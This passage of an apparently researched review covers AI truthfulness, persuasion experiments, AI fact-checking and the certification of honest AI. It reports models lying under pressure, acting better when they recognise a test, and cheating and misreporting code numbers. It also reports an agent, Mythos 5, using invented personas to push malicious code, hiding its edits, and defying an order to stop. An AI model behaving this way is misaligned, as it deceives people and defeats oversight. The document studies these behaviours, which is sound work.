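The main argument for making them independent is that developers benefit from good scores. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and graded the answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. No chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several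 presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact published its own model answers, so readers can see what the grading was based on.

A test of 22 questions can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Evans and colleagues point out that evaluators need thousands of questions to measure a rate of one negligent falsehood in 1,000 answers, so they would have to automate at least part of the grading.

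*Risks from AI persuasion* gives reasons to fear certification bodies. It criticizes Facebook's fact-checking for relying more on appeals to experts than on good arguments, and its moderators for wrongly removing posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If a certification body had made the same judgement, every certified assistant might have repeated it. In one of the essay's pessimistic scenarios, companies under pressure to fight false news train AI systems to reply to disputed posts, and improve the replies by measuring how well they combat disinformation. The result is much like propaganda for whatever the authorities currently believe. The essay also warns that once very persuasive AI is common, the people who control it could take over any scheme for certifying truthfulness.

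To limit these dangers, Evans and colleagues want the rules to target only egregious falsehoods. They want adjudicators to publish much of their reasoning, treat many rulings as provisional and give little weight to precedent. They also suggest learning from Wikipedia, which many people can correct, and from prediction markets, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. Tarsney would let governments require an AI check on machine-written content only with very strong assurances of neutrality, for example if the AI had been trained on feedback from a random sample of the population. Such feedback would guard against a party line, but not against mistakes that most people share.

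The fear of censorship is most convincing when one body has binding power over disputed questions, and much less convincing when several competing evaluators test for clear errors and publish their methods. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an optimistic scenario in which independent groups set the standards, certified AIs tend to report what different groups say instead of giving their own answer, and most people are fairly happy with this. Such a scheme would protect people less against skilful selection of true facts than against clear errors. Nobody has a good way to judge an AI that understands a subject better than its evaluators do, so evaluators would have to either reject claims that may be true or let the AI lie freely.

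### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures models' factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and whether they decline to answer when they lack that knowledge. A model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones and has no points deducted for declining, which gives a net score between −100 and 100. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

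When Fable 5.2 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that rate was only 4%. A model with a 4% rate that answered just half the questions correctly would be wrong on 2% of all questions. Its net score would be 48, well below Fable 5.2's, but it would state about one-sixth as many falsehoods. A person who wants protection from falsehood might reasonably prefer it. Excessive caution can produce an even lower rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions.

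Progress on this test has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. The current version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the improvement.

A model with accurate beliefs may still lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Scale AI, which publishes a ranking of models on the test, gives the example of the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The tester first gives the model a prompt designed to make it lie about the figure, then asks for the figure three times without pressure to find out what the model believes. If the model's answer under pressure contradicts that belief, it has lied. A model that believes the rate was 14%, and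 says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

The test has more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these include prompts to continue a draft containing falsehoods, invent statistics, or defend a falsehood the model has already told.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment with this method in which about 83% yielded to the pressure. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest, and better reasoning sometimes made deception more sophisticated. Some models from 2026 did much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK, compared with 90.3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored only 80% on a separate test of whether it rejects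 questions built on a false premise.

Later models haven't always improved on this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often asserted things it knew to be false when told to by its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users arrive. If a defending AI had this weakness, the company that wrote its instructions could get it to lie to users.

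Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. In some other tests, it misreported the numbers it had used in its code. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work.

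Anthropic's own audit is further evidence of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse. As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues had suggested in 2021 checking the first few hundred real conversations after a system's release for falsehoods, with the users' consent.

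## How strongly AI can persuade people

How much protection people need from persuasive AI depends partly on how much a conversation with it can change their minds. Researchers usually measure this by having a chatbot argue for an assigned position, then comparing the opinions of people who talked to it with those of people who did not.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments of this kind. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part. All but a control group talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and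 after. The pay was the same for two turns of conversation as for the maximum of ten, but participants talked for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

Conversations with a model moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

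### What makes a model persuasive

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. Their only known difference was post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a very large body of text.

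Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own post-training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations hardly helped. They got better results by training a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then having the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where the large companies' safeguards don't apply.

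Tailoring the argument to the listener mattered less than many people had feared. Some models received a participant's age, education, political party and stated reasons for their opinion, but this increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point.

The instructions given to the model made a larger difference. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points, or 27% more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques from political campaigning, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. The number of checkable claims a model made explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiments.

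### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, then used a version of it with web search to rate their accuracy. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but most of the methods that made models more persuasive also lowered that share.

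| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open-weight models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3 points, possibly zero | +4.9 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
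| Instruction to use invented facts, compared with the instruction to use facts | −0.7 points, possibly zero | −2.5 points |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the falsehoods may appear because a model making a great many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

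The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made about 22 checkable claims in each of those conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate. In the average conversation it made fewer than six, and 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

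Removing the most persuasive AI's false claims would still leave about 15 accurate ones. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that held for single claims, which the experiments did not test, the removal would lower the AI's persuasive effect by about 2 of its 15.9 points. A defence that only catches falsehoods could therefore leave most of the persuasion in place. An AI that states only true things but picks them to suit one side, like Tarsney's imaginary news channel, might be nearly as effective as one that also makes mistakes. But an AI correcting a false belief can also draw on many facts.

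### Elections and debates

Presidential candidates are a harder test, since many voters have firm opinions about them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Scientific American reported that more than 2,000 adults in the American experiment rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. About six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

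For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the 3.9-point shift is in preference, measured on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 on that scale will still vote for Trump, so the shift may change far fewer than 3.9% of votes.

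These chatbots also persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, but some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models have better information on some subjects than on others, which would make their errors uneven even when they are instructed to be truthful. As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas people outside a laboratory often don't know this.

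*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) tested whether an AI persuades better than a person, which the evidence above does not show. In the study, 820 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the participant. Compared with a human opponent, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards by 81.7%. If the chance had been 50% against a person, it would have been about 64% against GPT-4 with this information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could easily be chance.

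*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, took this to mean that personal information was crucial to GPT-4's success. Later, much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make that doubtful. With about 150 debates in each condition, Salvi and colleagues could only narrow the increase in odds to between 26% and 161%, and they measured agreement after the debate, not weeks later. Their result is better evidence that GPT-4 could match an ordinary person in an argument than that personal information made it persuasive.

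### From opinions to actions

People often hold an opinion without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signatures counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about a non-political topic.

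The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue changed opinions well but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first, reached 23.7 points. With so few strategies to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. But the effects also occurred in different groups, with opinions changing mostly among people who had not supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mostly from people who already did.

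This is a problem for a defence based on fact-checking, because someone who already agrees with a cause may be persuaded to act on it without hearing a false claim, or even a new one. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the result may not carry over to decisions like refusing a vaccine.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments share the weakness that the researchers paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation. Outside a survey, most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, and one that keeps raising the subject may put them off. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began conspicuously inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

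Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

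Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes. The hidden persuasion would have shifted 1%, and the margin of error for that estimate includes zero.

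One reason is that the AI rarely had a chance to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% still had not seen a mention of basic income. But this doesn't explain all of the difference. Even if the effect fell entirely on the 60% who did see a mention, they moved by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a conversation about the subject.

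A slanted chatbot can change people's opinions of the subject they discuss with it. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' opinions of social media became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift measured 0.101 three weeks later.

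Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting to change many minds would have to persuade openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. This is the best available evidence on ordinary use, and it suggests that the figures from paid conversations are an upper range for what a chatbot could do to the general public. But it concerns one policy that few people think about, and it is weak evidence about someone like Allan Brooks, who raised the subject himself and came back to it for three weeks. People who confide in a chatbot about their health, marriage or discoveries give it the opportunity to persuade them that Velez and colleagues had such trouble creating.

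### Many accounts with one operator

Unlike a chatbot in a conversation, which has to persuade with what it writes, a large group of fake accounts can also persuade through its size, because people reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that any one stranger is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false. Ten endorsements that seem independent would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and make the reader about 99.9% sure, even if none of them is convincing on its own. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the endorsements together justify no more confidence than a single one would, which is at most 67%.

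In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms at once. Older networks of fake accounts were detectable because they posted the same text at the same times, which a swarm could avoid. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work, or send a journalist large amounts of abuse that seems to come from thousands of different people.

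Actual influence operations have had less dramatic results. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human staff limited how much it could post and how quickly it could adapt. AI would loosen those limits, but it would not by itself spread the messages beyond a small part of the public.

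A newer operation, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If that works, an AI assistant could later repeat the false stories to people who ask it to check what they have read.

Neither of these operations was a swarm in the full sense, and Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as possible under certain conditions. When the study by Hackenburg and colleagues appeared in *Science*, AISI saw little evidence so far of large-scale malicious persuasion using conversational AI. The threat from swarms is plausible, but nobody has measured it the way researchers have measured the effect of conversations with AI.

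Schroeder and colleagues doubt that a friendly swarm of AI accounts could compete on equal terms with a hostile one, because social media often rewards outrage and fear over careful argument. A swarm is also persuasive because it can pretend to be a thousand concerned citizens, which an honest defender can't do. Platforms can instead look for signs of coordination between accounts, which does not require them to decide what is true.

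### An AI that deceives for its own task

Fake accounts need not belong to a propagandist. In a July 2026 security exercise, AISI had AI agents search a simulated network for a protected piece of data. To measure the agents' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

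In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used accounts for several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

This was one failed attempt on a few people, so it gives little evidence of how well AI persuades. It matters more because it shows that an AI may try. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception arose from its persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but it behaved the same way in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also warned that in several cases only the alertness of the people involved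 prevented a worse outcome.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, and it may have sincerely believed this. To check, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task in a harmless simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

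Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, which they call a form of motivated reasoning. This is like the sun-hat seller that comes to believe whatever sells hats, except that Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked separately. Most honesty tests only question a model, so they could miss how it behaves during a long task.

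Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described the results it was getting as fabricated, so its figure may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Anthropic's later models tried this in at most 1% of runs, but they were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion.

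## Whether a truthful AI can correct false beliefs

In the experiments on political persuasion, AI systems changed people's minds mainly with facts. An AI that says only true things might therefore be able to talk people out of false beliefs. A stronger claim is that truth gives such an AI an advantage over one that is free to lie. If only the first claim holds, what people believe may depend on which kind of AI they talk to more.

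### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test because, according to influential psychological accounts, believing in them meets deep needs, which makes believers resist counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the counterevidence in earlier studies had been too weak and too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. One group then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person had given. A control group discussed an unrelated subject.

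The conversations lowered belief in the theory discussed by about 20%. Someone who began at 80 would end at 64 and still think the theory more likely true than false, so the typical result was more doubt rather than a change of mind. The effect was still present two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs and extended to theories the conversations had not covered. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims examined as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

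In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems in the data from the experiment it had published. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The main finding looks safe. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers with complete ratings and still show belief falling by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

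### Facts, tone and trust in AI

Later experiments tested which part of the conversation mattered. *Just the facts* describes a test of eight versions on 1,297 people, in which the effect persisted through most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, conclude from this line of work that relevant facts and evidence matter most.

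People do not seem to change their minds because they trust AI as an impartial authority. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, in an experiment on 955 people, that the effect persisted when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* even concludes that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. One AI tailored its arguments to the information each person gave, and another to the person's values. Both also checked the claims. Both worked better than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither clearly beat the other. The people who believed the fraud claims most strongly changed their views most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief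 in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from the Anti-Defamation League, found that conversations with AI also durably reduced belief in those theories. The League campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study.

Specific facts seem to help most. According to PsyPost, an analysis by the researcher Stasielowicz of pooled data from about 28,000 people suggests that examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers works better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events can also help.

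False beliefs about new events are harder to correct because few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among people who suspected a conspiracy, talking with Google's Gemini for about seven minutes lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with a chat about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Each drop was very roughly a tenth of the starting level, or half the proportional drop in the 2024 study.

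Another group read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. The list lowered belief by only about one point, so most of the effect came from the conversation. Answering a person's own suspicions apparently matters as well as supplying facts. When almost nothing about Trump's attacker was public, Gemini argued less from evidence and more often urged people to be cautious and rely on credible sources. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training had ended before his death.

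### The same method used to mislead

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. Because people started near the middle of the scale, their belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

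| AI system | Change in belief when the AI promoted the theory | Change when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. People rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's and said it gave them more new information. In the first experiment, the promoting AI also increased their trust in AI more. These results are evidence against truth having a general advantage, at least in its average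 effect on belief.

Arguing for the truth had a larger effect on two other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than nine points with every model, and each rise could have been due to chance.

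People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe. If so, falsehoods from an AI would spread from person to person less easily than corrections. But nobody published these posts, and a private belief can still affect whether someone votes or accepts a vaccine.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the AI promoted the claim, and 10% sure after the correction.

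The correction reversed the harm, but hearing the lies first may have left people believing the theory more than they otherwise would have. Those who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about twice as far as those who heard the lies and then the correction. The correction also had advantages that are rarely all present when someone meets a false story online: it came minutes after the lie, rebutted the exact claims the first AI had made, and reached people who had just learned of the deception.

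### Requiring the AI to be accurate

An instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the AI promoting false beliefs much more than the AI debunking them. The promoting AI raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while the debunking AI lowered it by about as much as before. The share of plainly false claims in the promoting AI's conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The instruction worked partly because the AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when the AI did promote the theory, its effect on belief was only 64% of the standard model's.

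Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory still rose by about five points. The AI picked suggestive facts and left out context, as the news channel does in Tarsney's example. A rule against false statements therefore gives truth an advantage but isn't enough to stop an AI from misleading people.

Even without such an instruction, some models resist promoting falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four models that they could invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was assigned to do so, and it argued against the theory in most of the others. It lowered belief by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models usually complied, and 41% to 89% of the claims they made for the theories were false.

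Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures are of little use for judging which company's systems are safest today. They do show that a developer can make a capable model hard to use for deception. But a propagandist can choose a more compliant model or run an open-weight one, so a model's refusal protects people only from deception by that model.

### A single verdict on a headline

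An AI can answer a person's doubts over several turns of conversation. Fact-checking often consists of a single verdict, which can do harm if it is mistaken or uncertain.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, later published in the journal *PNAS*), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw assessments by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled only three true and four false, and gave an unsure verdict on the other 13.

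ChatGPT's assessments did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People who saw them were about 13 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false. They were also about nine points more likely to believe false headlines that it had labeled uncertain, perhaps because they took the label as a sign that the story could be true. Only two false headlines were in that group, so the second result is less certain.

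The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones. A fact-checker can therefore help a lot by confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT did badly. DeVerna told PsyPost that the version tested is now outdated. That version often replied that it had no information about an event, whereas an AI with web search can search for it.

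### AI-written notes on X

The largest test of AI fact-checking in everyday use is on the social network X. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to posts, called notes, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too, but people still rate them. In February 2026, X also began having its AI assistant, Grok, draft some notes for volunteers to refine, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

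*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that qualified for display in June 2026, and that the daily number of such notes had grown by 86% since AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes and on the Community Writer, so they were evaluating their own product.

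Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes written by their own AI system with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. People on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But 13% of the AI notes qualified for display, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI notes had usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, because AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

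These ratings measure helpfulness, which is only indirect evidence of truth. Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones, but they were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

The growth of AI notes also gives a few people a lot of influence over what gets corrected. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half, according to Indicator. It warned that the languages and topics these accounts cover reflect how their operators set them up. Volunteers can reject bad notes, but rating notes doesn't fill the gaps in what the AIs cover.

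### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

X users can also have a post fact-checked within seconds by tagging Grok under it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They also had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok did about as well as a professional, but the standard is weak because the professionals disagreed with each other about 40% of the time.

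Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts to be true. People who doubt a post are apparently about as likely to doubt a true one as a false one. Community Notes can't help people who doubt a true post, because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate. A chatbot can, though only about 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source that users could check.

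### Who agrees to talk to the corrector

Some participants leave the conversation even though researchers pay them to have it. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with three from the conversation about pets and none from the group reading the list of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues say that getting people to engage with an AI about conspiracies is a substantial challenge.

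People who do engage with a corrective AI may choose one they already find agreeable. Renault and colleagues found that the people asking Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican and those asking Perplexity leaned Democratic. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found in an experiment on climate claims that people who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to perceive more credibility. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier for it to persuade, whether toward true beliefs or false ones.

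The number of people an AI talks to can therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a truthful AI and a lying one are each as persuasive as the standard GPT-4o, so that in conversations with uncertain people, the liar raises belief in the false theory by an average of 11.9 points and the truthful AI lowers it by 12.9. If the liar talks to three such people for every one the truthful AI talks to, belief across the four rises by an average of (3 × 11.9 − 12.9) / 4, or 5.7 points.

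### Who speaks first

Corrections on social media usually arrive late. Community Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). In data it cites, 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about in Wack and Warren's sample carried a visible note.

AI writers are reducing the delay. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post in June 2026, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. But even in its fastest feed, half of the posts were already more than three hours old when they reached it, and the volunteers still had to rate the note. Grok answers sooner, but only after someone is suspicious enough to ask, and often few people see its answers.

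An AI that tries to correct a false belief late may also face someone who argues back. Researchers tested seven models by repeating the same false statement throughout a conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). The models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. At the higher rate, an AI that usually tells the truth would probably agree several times with a person who asked as often as Allan Brooks did.

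### How long a correction lasts

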